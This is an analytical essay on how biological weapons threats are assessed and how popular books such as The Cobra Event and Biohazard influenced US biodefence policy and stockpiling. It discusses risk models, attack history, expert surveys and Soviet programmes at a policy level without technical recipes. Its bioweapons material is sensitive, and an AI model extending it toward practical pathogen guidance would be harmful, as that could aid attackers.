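# Biological threat assessment in the public press: how popular accounts of engineered pathogens shape policy debate

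## How experts assess the threat of biological weapons

Biological weapons are bacteria, viruses or toxins used deliberately to cause illness or death in humans, animals or crops. Several states built arsenals of them in the twentieth century. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling. Governments keep much of what they know about these weapons secret, so most of the public and many politicians have learned about them from books, staged exercises and the press. Since the 1990s these accounts have often focused on *engineered pathogens*, disease-causing microbes whose genes people have deliberately changed. Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is an early example and Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War* (2026) a recent one.

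Specialists use *threat assessments*, which are structured judgements of who could and would carry out an attack, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm it would do. Popular accounts more often present a *scenario*, the story of one possible attack or accident, which usually assumes that the early steps succeed. Every account also has a *frame*, its selection of facts, causes and remedies. Even when they describe the same microbe, a novel about a lone killer suggests policing as the remedy, while a memoir about a Soviet laboratory suggests arms control.

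An assessment begins with the attacker, because the odds at every later step depend on who is trying. State programmes have laboratories, staff and years of funding, but a government that uses a biological weapon risks retaliation and disease among its own people. Terrorist groups have less money and have to hide, and lone attackers have even less money. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) counts up to five people as lone attackers if they act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. Outbreaks can also start by accident, as in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site at Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Evidence about one of these dangers applies poorly to the others. The secret Soviet programme employed thousands of scientists, so its results are weak evidence of what one graduate could do, and studying either helps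 little in estimating how often laboratories leak.

### The basic calculation

Risk analysts express the harm to expect from a given kind of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that step 1 succeeds × chance that step 2 succeeds × … × harm if every step succeeds

In a hypothetical example, somebody attempts a five-step attack once every five years. Each step works half the time, and the attack kills 10,000 people if all five work. The chance of that is 0.5⁵ = 0.03125, or about 3%. At 0.2 attempts a year, the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.03125 × 10,000, or a little over 60 deaths a year. This is a long-run average. In nearly every year nobody would die, but about once in 160 years an attack would kill 10,000 people.

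Improvements matter most when they affect several steps at once. If a new technology made one of the five steps certain, the chance of success would double to about 6%. If it raised all five from 50% to 80%, the chance would rise to about 33%, more than ten times the starting figure.

When analysts multiply the chances of success at each step, each figure has to be the chance for people who completed the earlier steps, who are not a random sample of everyone who tries. Suppose that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate among everyone who starts is 50% per step, and multiplying that average across the five steps gives a 3% chance of overall success. But the skilled half complete all five steps 59% of the time, so about 30% of all attempts succeed, nearly ten times the estimate.

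A scenario keeps only the last term, the number of deaths if an attack succeeds. It starts with an attacker who has the microbe and knows how to use it, which amounts to assuming one attempt and a 100% chance of success at each step. In the invented example, that leaves 10,000 deaths. The figure may be accurate, and it can help hospital planners prepare for a successful attack, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is.

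Righetti's report gives a recent version of the full calculation for lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. It has six inputs: the number of people of a given type, the share who could do the technical work, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an outbreak takes hold, and the deaths if it does. Righetti built the model to study how AI might change the odds, but its baseline assumes no help from AI. In that baseline, the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%), and expected deaths are about 2,000 a year (range 146 to 35,000). Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave similar middle values. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from an event that has never happened and that Righetti thinks would kill about 2.5 million people.

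### The record of attacks

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon as part of a plan to influence a county election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage, according to the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

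In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory and died before any trial. Many people took the letters as proof that the catastrophic predictions of the 1990s had been right. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, drew nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the anthrax appeared to come from a US laboratory whose capabilities far exceeded anything a terrorist could achieve. The letters are good evidence that an insider might use such a weapon, though not that an outsider could make one.

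Researchers at the University of Maryland keep a database of cases in which groups or individuals outside government pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and only 28 of those involved a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the data has used a toxin, a poison from a living organism, which cannot spread from person to person. Binder found that the attackers generally lacked chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely uncommon and limited to criminal cases involving insiders. The database uses only public sources, so it omits any plot that the authorities kept secret.

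A list this short supports calm and alarm about equally well. The argument for calm is that determined people have tried for decades and mostly failed. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum Shinrikyo several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, a prediction that analysts could compare with events some 25 years later. Others can argue for alarm because a few decades are too short a time to observe a rare disaster.

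The chance that a terrorist group or lone attacker will kill thousands of people with a pathogen is hard to estimate from the historical record. A record of forty years without such an attack would be almost certain if the true chance were 0.01% a year, but would still occur about one time in twenty if it were 7% a year. Such a record is therefore compatible with a negligible danger, and just about compatible with even odds of a catastrophe in the next decade.

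The record also looks different when it includes attacks by states. Japan's army attacked Chinese cities with disease before and during the Second World War. In a *Book review* of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a blogger writing as Georgia puts the deaths at 200,000 to 600,000. Historians disagree widely about the toll, but any of these figures far exceeds the number of people terrorists have killed with biological agents.

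### Government risk models

Because there had been so few biological attacks to count, the US government tried to estimate the risk from its component parts. A 2004 presidential directive required an assessment of biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. DHS asked a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method. The committee published its findings in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*.

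The committee analyzed the model in a chapter called *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*. The model used an event tree, a method from nuclear reactor safety. The tree started with the decision to attack and branched at each of 17 stages into the possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Dozens of weapons experts supplied the probabilities. Risk analysts call a single path through the tree a scenario, and many scenarios ended early because the attacker failed or the police stepped in. The software multiplied the probabilities along each path, multiplied the result by the estimated deaths, and combined the paths into a risk score for each of 28 pathogens, only one of which was engineered.

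The DHS model does the basic calculation on a very large scale, and the committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on it until DHS had corrected its faults. The committee criticized the model for false detail, because its tree allowed in theory for as many as 350 million paths per pathogen but used as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities. The part of the model that simulated the spread of disease needed data that did not exist for any pathogen on the list. The committee also objected that DHS had divided all the results by an unpublished constant, so readers could see which pathogen ranked highest but not whether it was expected to cause ten deaths a year or ten thousand.

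The most fundamental objection was that the model treated a terrorist's choices as chance events, like earthquakes or failing valves. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) restated this objection for a wider audience by imagining such a model applied to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have assigned a small probability to al-Qaeda's choice of target and another to its choice of weapon. The product would have been tiny, so the risk would have looked insignificant.

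This argument is weaker than it looks as a point about arithmetic, because a tiny probability for one exact plot is compatible with a high probability that some plot succeeds, and an event tree adds up the probabilities of all the plots. It is still a strong argument about how attackers choose. Suppose an attacker has ten possible plans, one with a 50% chance of success and nine with a 1% chance each. An attacker who picks at random succeeds about 6% of the time, while one who can recognise the best plan succeeds 50% of the time. The committee therefore wanted the analysis to work out which plan would best serve the terrorist's aims and treat that as the terrorist's choice, rather than use an expert's guess as DHS had.

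DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a technical review of the committee's draft. Its staff wrote that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when estimating probabilities. They accepted only one of the mathematical errors that the committee alleged, and it had not affected the results. A simpler analysis that they had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. They also argued persuasively that a model in which the attacker always picks the most damaging plan becomes worst-case planning. Real terrorists do not know which plan is best, and even the US government, after a decade of simulations, cannot always predict what an attack would do. In the example of the ten plans, the figure returns to 1% if the attacker trusts the wrong one.

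Past cases support both sides. The September 11 hijackers found a weakness and exploited it, much as the committee's hypothetical attacker would. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had money, time and fanatical staff.

Arms-control specialists also complained that official assessments contained too little about real adversaries. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes a long habit of starting from vulnerabilities and worst cases, with little or no attention to what known groups intended or could do. It cites 2006 testimony by the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, who warned Congress that a focus on technology alone can lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality."

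Official assessments share some habits of popular accounts. DHS also prepared "Material Threat Assessments" for single pathogens, which used plausible, high-consequence scenarios to estimate how many people an attack would expose. The committee that found the data insufficient for the model did not question the focus on mass-casualty attacks, and opened its own report by warning of possibly millions of casualties from a technology now available "even to deranged individuals".

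### Expert surveys

In 2004 and 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, a leading advocate of arms control, invited 132 specialists whom he and his staff had picked to take part in a survey, and 85 did. Seventy-nine of them estimated the chance of a major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 20% and a mean of 32.6%.

Nearly two decades later, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reexamined the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. No such attack had happened, which contradicts the respondents who answered 100% but does not prove the panel wrong. If 20% was the right answer, a decade without an attack was still four times as likely as a decade with one. Booker and colleagues also found an unusually large number of answers between 50% and 59%, which is often a sign that people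 write "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. Lugar, whose aim was to draw attention to the spread of weapons, had warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most later documents that cite it omit the warning.

Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) returned to expert judgement in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, published in *Science*, with a US funding policy in mind. The government had suspended funding for some *gain-of-function research* on influenza, meaning experiments that give a microbe new or stronger properties, until the risks had been weighed against the benefits. Boddie and colleagues argued that assessing the security risk of this research first required estimates of how likely biological weapons were to threaten the country and how exposed legitimate research was to misuse. They described this kind of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty".

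More recent exercises have added forecasters with a record of accurate predictions in other fields, and estimates still differ widely. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a tournament with 14 questions about biological risk, in which specialists and forecasters differed by up to a hundredfold on engineered pathogens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters about AI.

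Surveys of experts measure disagreement better than they measure danger. The average estimate depends on which experts are surveyed, and people who have made biological weapons their career may well think them more important than others do. Because experts disagree, a reporter can find a well-qualified one to call an attack either inevitable or nearly impossible.

### Past programmes and tacit knowledge

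For *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. She compared what five programmes had spent with what they had achieved: those of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years. It filled bombs with several traditional agents, but by her account its work on engineered pathogens never got past the exploratory stage. The United States spent about $700 million over 27 years and produced a small arsenal. Iraq and South Africa spent tens of millions of dollars each, Iraq on ineffective bombs and South Africa on poisons for assassination.

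She attributes this to analysts having borrowed their picture from nuclear weapons. The hard part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material, and whoever has it is well on the way. The material for biological weapons is easier to get, and the hard part is using it. Living organisms change, die and behave differently from one laboratory to the next. Handling them depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and by working with others, and that is hard to pass on in writing. On a large project, much of this knowledge belongs to the team, and no single member has all of it.

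Such knowledge is easily lost, as an example from outside biology shows. In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy found that it no longer knew how to make a foam for its nuclear warheads, because the documents were inadequate and the people who had done the work had retired. Developing a substitute took nine years and $70 million. Georgia's review describes students in a college laboratory who tried to keep a routine cell culture alive, which laboratories all over the world do every day. They had equipment, some money, the internet and weekly help from someone who did this work professionally, but after five months the project had stalled.

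Secrecy makes these problems worse. Scientists who are forbidden to talk to colleagues cannot learn from them, and managers who cannot bring in outsiders have to trust what their staff tell them. In the Soviet Union, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo, staff were punished for failure, so they reported results they had not achieved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that assessments that track only purchases of equipment and materials, and so leave out several steps of the basic calculation, will overestimate the threat.

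Five programmes are a small sample, however, and outsiders know most about the ones that collapsed or got caught. The standard of success also matters. An army wants a weapon that is reliable, storable and suited to its bombs, but a programme that falls short of this might still have produced something useful to a terrorist. Georgia also points out that the book leaves out Japan's wartime programme, which had steady leadership and ample resources and killed on a huge scale.

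The main reply to the tacit-knowledge argument is that a group can acquire the skills it lacks or do without them. A group with money can hire people who already have the skills, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself counts foreign technical help among the things that change a programme's prospects. Skills can also be taught, as they are at universities. Righetti's sources disagree about how hard the relevant skills are for a science graduate to acquire, with answers ranging from difficult to very difficult, but not impossible. Machines and commercial services can also make a skill unnecessary. For example, reading a genome once took thousands of hours of expert handwork and is now routine.

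Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies to the point about machines that new tools seldom automate a whole task, that they break down, and that it takes experience to notice a wrong result. Georgia, who accepts most of the book, thinks the dispute depends on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own condition that expertise will remain a barrier unless technology can make biological materials predictable and controllable. Synthetic biologists, who engineer living systems, are trying to do exactly that. The history of programmes that closed decades ago can't settle the dispute. Settling it requires experiments on what beginners can do with current tools, and researchers have only recently begun to run them. For now, the argument that expertise is a barrier applies most to an untrained person acting alone and very little to a trained insider, who already has the tacit knowledge.

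According to the book, some groups, including al-Qaeda, took up biological weapons partly because they had learned that their enemies feared these weapons. If so, a frightening popular account can raise the first term of the calculation, the number of attempts, even if it contains no technical information.

### Questions for a popular account

The calculation, the record and the three methods suggest five questions to ask of any novel, memoir, exercise or investigation about an engineered pathogen.

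- Who is the attacker? A state, a group, a loner and a leaking laboratory have different odds at every step, and evidence about one of them may not apply to the others.
- Does the account assume success? If it begins with a finished weapon, its death toll is the last term of the calculation, and the likelihood has to come from somewhere else.
- What shows that the attack is feasible? A completed experiment is stronger evidence than a former insider's memory, and both are stronger than the observation that some of the materials are on sale.
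- Who vouches for it? Experts disagree so widely that one name proves little. It helps to know whether the person has done laboratory work of this kind, and whether others with the same background agree.
- What policy followed? A law or a budget that comes after a book may have been on its way already. A politician who cites the book as a reason is better evidence, and a record of what that politician thought beforehand is better again.

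## The Hot Zone, The Cobra Event and President Clinton's biodefence policy

Richard Preston, an American journalist who wrote for *The New Yorker*, published *The Hot Zone* (1994), a factual account of Ebola and related viruses, and *The Cobra Event* (1997), a novel about a lethal engineered virus. President Bill Clinton knew both books, and within months of reading the novel he asked Congress for money to protect civilians from biological attack. The story that the novel started American biodefence spending has circulated ever since.

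### The Hot Zone

In 1989 a type of Ebola virus broke out among imported monkeys in Reston, Virginia. Preston told the story as suspense in his bestseller *The Hot Zone*. A relative of a virus that had killed most of its victims in Africa was loose a short drive from the White House, and an Army team in protective suits went in to destroy the animals.

No one fell ill, although four animal handlers showed signs of infection. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) calls the affair a "nonevent" and points out that some people had been in contact with the monkeys for up to six weeks before the authorities heard of the problem. Ebola takes between two and 21 days to cause symptoms, so a strain that was dangerous to humans would probably have made someone sick by then.

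That verdict relies partly on hindsight. Specialists had good reason to act, because they feared at the time that people would catch the virus and could not yet know that this strain was harmless to humans. Still, readers of *The Hot Zone* learn how bad an outbreak could have been but very little about how likely one was.

The magazine's comparison of Ebola with tuberculosis has also aged badly. It put deaths from Ebola at about 25 a year, against 3 million from tuberculosis in 1997, but an Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016. Preston's broader warning about natural viruses holds up better than his treatment of Reston. In a 1999 essay that TIME republished in part during the COVID-19 pandemic, he predicted that air travel would carry a new virus from a tropical city to New York within days or weeks.

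The senator who opened a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing on epidemics and bioterrorism said that *The Hot Zone* had got him thinking about the subject. His remark shows how easily an account of a natural outbreak among monkeys could become part of an argument about terrorists.

### The Cobra Event

Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* came out in October 1997. In it, a deranged scientist acting alone has combined parts of several real viruses into a new one, which he tests on people in New York and Washington. A young pathologist from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tries to trace the source. Victims at first think they have a cold, but later bite off their own lips and fingers. Preston gives one man the skills of a state weapons programme, and the virus already works as a weapon when the story begins.

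About half of the book reads like Preston's journalism. He tells readers in a note that the science is real or based on what is possible, and he thanks a long list of experts. In *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2006), the historian of science Susan Wright identifies several of his advisers. She writes that the senior Navy official Richard Danzig helped Preston gain access inside the government and made literary suggestions. She also names two people who advised him quietly: William Patrick, who had developed biological weapons for the US Army before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, and Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service.

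Another adviser was Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had counselled the Pentagon for years. He reportedly persuaded Preston to replace his original anthrax attack with an engineered virus, which was less plausible. He is also said to have suggested that the killer die at the end, to discourage imitators. If the first story is right, an expert proposed one of the least realistic elements of the novel, and the number of advisers is a poor guide to how plausible the plot is.

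### From the novel to the national stockpile

What happened next is known from a few sources, including Clinton's memoir *My Life*, the memoir of his counterterrorism official Richard Clarke, and *Germs* (2001), by the *New York Times* reporters Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, who interviewed many of the participants. Wright draws on all of these sources.

By Clinton's account, he heard of the novel in late December 1997 at a private gathering in Hilton Head, South Carolina. He asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could alter existing viruses or combine smallpox with another deadly virus. Venter said this was possible and urged him to read *The Cobra Event*. Clinton was therefore asking about engineered pathogens before anyone recommended the book to him.

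Clinton read *The Cobra Event* and, according to Crowley's review of *Germs*, pressed it on friends and officials, including Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House. The review says Clinton also had the Pentagon brief him on whether the plot could happen. According to Wright, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, answered that the scenario was "theoretically plausible". She takes the military to have thought such an attack possible but unlikely for a while, a judgment well short of a full threat assessment.

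In March 1998 Clarke staged a secret exercise for about forty senior officials, including members of the cabinet. In his memoir he recalls that Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had told him to scare them into caring about the problem. William Haseltine, who ran a genetics company, supplied the scenario, which also featured an invented hybrid virus. The officials soon found that they had little idea how to respond. According to Wright, the exercise did not address whether anyone could make such a virus or whether terrorists could obtain it.

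On 10 April Clinton met seven outside experts at the White House, with much of his cabinet listening. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, whom TIME quotes, wrote in 2006 that he held the meeting "as a result of having read" the novel. The White House gave other reasons. Its *Roundtable on Genetic Engineering and Biological Weapons* (1998) cites the president's longstanding interest and his January proposal for international inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. In the USIS Washington File's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998), the press secretary, Mike McCurry, says only that Clinton had wanted a thorough briefing and that much of the discussion involved classified material. Neither document mentions Preston, but this is weak evidence against Crenshaw's account, since a press office has little reason to publicize that a president got an idea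 from a novel.

Wright, drawing on *Germs* and Clarke, reports that Clinton raised the novel's themes and asked the experts whether such fears were plausible, and that they assured him they were. Their agreement is less impressive because Clarke's office had picked the guests with help from three of them, Lederberg, Young and Venter. Only Barbara Rosenberg, an arms-control advocate, stressed the need to strengthen the treaty. Some of the others had business interests in the outcome. Thomas Monath's company was seeking a contract to make smallpox vaccine, and Venter argued for federal spending on gene sequencing, his own field.

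The experts then sent the White House a plan. Young had suggested about $100 million a year, but Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. They settled on almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines. *Germs* is the main source for these negotiations.

Clinton announced the new policy at the US Naval Academy on 22 May 1998. One of the three accompanying presidential directives reorganised counterterrorism and made Clarke its national coordinator. The others covered computer networks and how to keep the government running after an attack. In the same speech, Clinton promised civilian stockpiles of medicines and vaccines, stronger public health systems and research on new treatments. The *Washington Post* had reported that officials were surprised at how fast he and his staff had moved.

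The request went to Congress on 8 June, according to *Combating Terrorism* (Hinton, 1999), testimony by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. It was for about $300 million, including $51 million for the stockpile. Clinton signed the stockpile money into law on 21 October, a year to the day after the novel's publication. In January 1999 he asked for $10 billion for all counterterrorism. Of that, $1.4 billion was for protection against chemical and biological attacks, according to Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*. Clarke wrote in a CDC journal that the health department's biodefence research would almost triple over two years.

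Before the directives were issued, the cartoon *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998) was already mocking the novel's role. It showed Clinton finding the book "far more frightening than the memo" and handing out $370 million. In August 1998 the *New York Times* traced his enthusiasm for biodefence to the novel. The following February Donna Shalala, the health secretary, opened an article about the programme by discussing *The Cobra Event*. By then the administration was using the book to explain its policy, but it could have done so even if the book had not influenced that policy.

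### What virologists and auditors said

Technology Review asked two virus specialists about Preston's plot. C. J. Peters of the CDC, who had helped lead the Army's response at Reston, said there was "no way in hell it would work." Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University, who had worked on viruses for half a century, gave it no chance of working. Their answers conflict with Hamre's and deserve more weight on a question of virology.

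Zinder also said that there was no evidence that biological warfare was useful, and that people in the Pentagon and popular writers were "making a living out of scaring people". His claim about usefulness is harder to accept, because Japan's wartime attacks on China are a counterexample, and showing that one virus could not exist does not show that anthrax would be useless as a weapon. Peters gave the magazine a rough estimate that Ebola, Lassa and similar viruses killed about 6,000 people a year worldwide, or perhaps ten times as many. The magazine's writer used the figure to argue that money for biodefence would do more good if spent on vaccines for common diseases.

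The GAO's auditors examined how the government had decided what to buy. In March 1999 Hinton told the Senate that the health department had drawn up its stockpile list without a formal threat and risk assessment. Health and medical officials had reached the list by consensus, without documenting how. They chose four diseases largely because each could cause mass casualties and strain hospitals. Several of the planned purchases did not match what the intelligence agencies thought terrorists were most likely to use. Hinton also quoted a CIA official who had testified that effective biological weapons were harder to make and use "than some popular literature seems to suggest."

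GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (1999), the full report that followed in September, found that nobody had produced a national risk assessment of chemical and biological terrorism. The auditors wrote that terrorists without a state's help would need specialised knowledge to obtain, process and spread most biological agents well enough to cause mass casualties, and that weather could still make an attack fail. They questioned whether the stockpile, as planned, was the best investment in medical preparedness. By then the health department's annual spending against terrorism had risen from $7 million in fiscal year 1996 to about $160 million in 1999. For 2000, Congress gave it $278 million, more than the $230 million requested.

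At a conference that February, Lederberg disagreed about terrorists' abilities, arguing that the small number of attacks reflected their experience and motives rather than a lack of capability. Aum Shinrikyo's failures are hard to reconcile with this argument.

The GAO did not dismiss the threat, and Hinton called it "unconscionable" not to prepare for a biological attack. Stockpiling against a disease that terrorists are unlikely to use may also be justified if an outbreak would kill enough people. But the auditors complained that the officials had considered mainly the damage an attack could do and had not weighed it against the likelihood of one. A novel tends to lead its readers to do the same, though it would be wrong to blame Preston for the officials' approach. Planners at the health department had their own reasons to think about full hospitals, and the GAO had been criticising the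 lack of risk assessments since 1997, before Clinton read the book.

### The case for other causes

Nearly every part of the 1998 policy had supporters before the novel existed. In 1990 Lederberg warned the first President Bush's national security adviser of a possible Iraqi attack on American civilians. A 1992 report for Congress, whose advisory panel included Lederberg, called for defences for civilians, including vaccines. In November 1993 Young organised an exercise about an anthrax attack on a subway. Danzig arranged briefings at the Pentagon in 1994 and 1995, though senior officials there stayed sceptical.

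Paul Pillar, then a senior CIA counterterrorism official, told Wright that interest in chemical and biological terrorism "just ballooned after the attack" on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. That June, Clinton signed a directive, which Clarke had drafted, that gave the highest priority to stopping terrorists from using such weapons and to dealing with the consequences if they did. Clarke recalls that Clinton talked incessantly in this period about an attack on an American city. In 1996 Congress voted $42.6 million to train and equip people to respond to one.

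Foreign programmes added to the worry. Details of the Soviet effort reached the government in the early 1990s, and Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme in 1995. In November 1997, during a dispute over inspections in Iraq, the defense secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax would kill half of Washington. Wright calls this a wild overestimate. Cohen's claim reached the public in the same season as Preston's novel.

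Clinton gave the book a modest place in his own explanation. In the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), held on 21 January that year, he began with the World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo attack, Oklahoma City and the attacks on American embassies in Africa, then discussed the size of the Soviet programmes. He mentioned novels only after that, remarking that people with imagination are sometimes right. He found *The Cobra Event* interesting partly because the experts Preston listed as sources seemed credible to him. He also mentioned a novel, whose title he had forgotten, about terrorists who shut down telephone networks.

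The record from 1995 supports Clinton's account, although a president has reason to play down the influence of a thriller, and it shows what he thought before he read the book. It also limits some of the looser claims, such as the suggestion in a history published by ABC-CLIO that his orders on terrorism between 1994 and 2000 were "perhaps" based on reading Preston's work and Laurie Garrett's *The Coming Plague*. *The Cobra Event* cannot explain any orders he issued before it was published.

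The timing of Clinton's shift on biodefence is consistent with the novel having influenced him, but it fits other explanations equally well. If the Tokyo attack, Iraq and lobbying by scientists had been enough, spending on civilian biodefence would probably have risen before 1998. Something moved the president in the first half of that year, when he was reading Preston. In the same months, however, a defector described the Soviet programme on American television in February, Clarke frightened the cabinet in March, and the dispute with Iraq continued.

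The novel also had ties to the people who wanted the policy. Danzig and Young had helped Preston, and Young later helped choose the experts who briefed Clinton. Venter recommended the book and then joined the same briefing. Lederberg contributed to the budget proposal and reportedly to the novel's plot. A small group had spent years trying to interest officials in the subject, and Preston's novel brought its ideas to the president in a form he read for pleasure, though the group would still have been making the same case without it.

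If Preston's work had a distinct effect on policy, it was probably the attention to engineered pathogens. Clinton's meeting was explicitly about genetic engineering. Wright thought engineered viruses belonged mainly to science fiction, and she finds it hard to explain through the usual fears about hostile states why his administration took them so seriously. Even here, the effect on spending was limited. The experts did recommend research on genetically modified pathogens, but the four diseases on the stockpile list were natural ones, including anthrax and smallpox, and nothing on the list was aimed at a virus like Preston's.

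Wright attributes the new policy mainly to persistent advocates in and around the government, and to a belief that hostile states or former Soviet scientists would supply terrorists with weapons. Politicians also feared being blamed if they ignored a warning and an attack followed, and scientists assured them that the money would help public health in any case. She treats *The Cobra Event* as one in a long series of alarming books, articles and broadcasts.

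Her study has limits. She interviewed nine participants and wrote as a critic of the turn towards military uses of biology, after the invasion of Iraq had made claims about hidden weapons look foolish. But she is right to treat *Germs* with care, as evidence of the mood in Washington as well as a source about it. She objects that *Germs* reported the alarm and left out the sceptics inside the government, such as Pillar, who thought that a focus on germs and chemicals drew money away from defence against bombs. Miller and Broad were also close to the story. Clinton opened the 1999 interview by thanking them for articles that had raised public awareness.

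On this evidence, *The Cobra Event* probably made Clinton more interested in biological weapons and may have brought the policy forward by some months. The sources fall well short of showing that it caused the policy.

### The stockpile after 1998

The government has turned to the new stockpile in several emergencies, none of which resembled the one in Preston's novel. It first prepared to do so at the end of 1999, in case computer failures at the turn of the year interrupted medical supplies. In 2001 it sent supplies to New York after the September 11 attacks and antibiotics to people exposed to the anthrax letters. During the influenza pandemic of 2009 it distributed tens of millions of masks, most of which it did not replace. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had to order 500 million more.

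A bad scenario may have led to a good policy. Drugs and masks work equally well whatever the reason for buying them, and the United States would have been worse off in 2001 without a civilian stockpile. Lederberg and others had argued from the start that biodefence would also help against natural disease. Critics may also have overestimated how easily the money could have gone to other uses. Congress approved it for protection against terrorists, and probably would not have approved the same sums for measles vaccine in poor countries.

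The argument is weaker for the larger programme that followed. By fiscal year 2004 the United States had spent $14.5 billion on civilian biodefence. Soon afterwards more than 700 biologists signed an open letter complaining that money was going to projects with little value for public health. Wright also cites reports that federal biodefence grants were replacing state spending on local health programmes. If so, part of the promised benefit was not additional.

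Clinton told Miller and Broad that he would be the happiest man on earth if, in twenty years, critics could call him a kook because nothing had happened. By that standard, either twenty quiet years or an attack would vindicate the spending. The GAO was more demanding and asked whether each purchase matched a danger that somebody had actually assessed. An antibiotic can be useful in several kinds of emergency, but a vaccine against one disease doesn't protect against others, and money spent on it can't be spent on masks.

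## Ken Alibek's Biohazard, the Dark Winter exercise and smallpox vaccination

Ken Alibek, the defector who described the Soviet biological weapons programme on American television in February 1998, was a physician and former army colonel. From 1988 to 1992 he had been second in command of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug agency that did much of the programme's work. Unlike the lone deranged scientist imagined in *The Cobra Event*, the thousands of scientists Alibek described were sane people with salaries and promotions, working for a government that had signed a treaty against such weapons.

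### How the Soviet programme came to light

Western governments had suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, especially after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. Satellite images could not settle whether the Soviets were making biological weapons, because a weapons plant looks much like a vaccine factory from above.

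The sceptics had understated the threat from the Soviet programme. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than most analysts had assumed. Some American officials at first doubted him. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviets were hiding something. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk, and in 1994 the team published evidence that the victims had lived and worked downwind of the military site.

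Alibek reached the United States in 1992, and the government debriefed him at length. Most Americans heard nothing of him until 1998, when he appeared on television, testified to Congress and talked to Richard Preston, who wrote about him in *The New Yorker*. His ideas were already reaching officials. Leitenberg's study for the US Army War College, *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), traces the hybrid smallpox virus in the White House's secret exercise of March 1998 to Alibek.

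His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), followed a year later. It opens with a hundred monkeys tethered on an island in the Aral Sea as a test cloud drifts towards them. It describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and a stockpile of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Alibek and Handelman write that the danger from Russia had fallen since the Soviet collapse, but that the knowledge had spread to "rogue regimes and terrorist groups".

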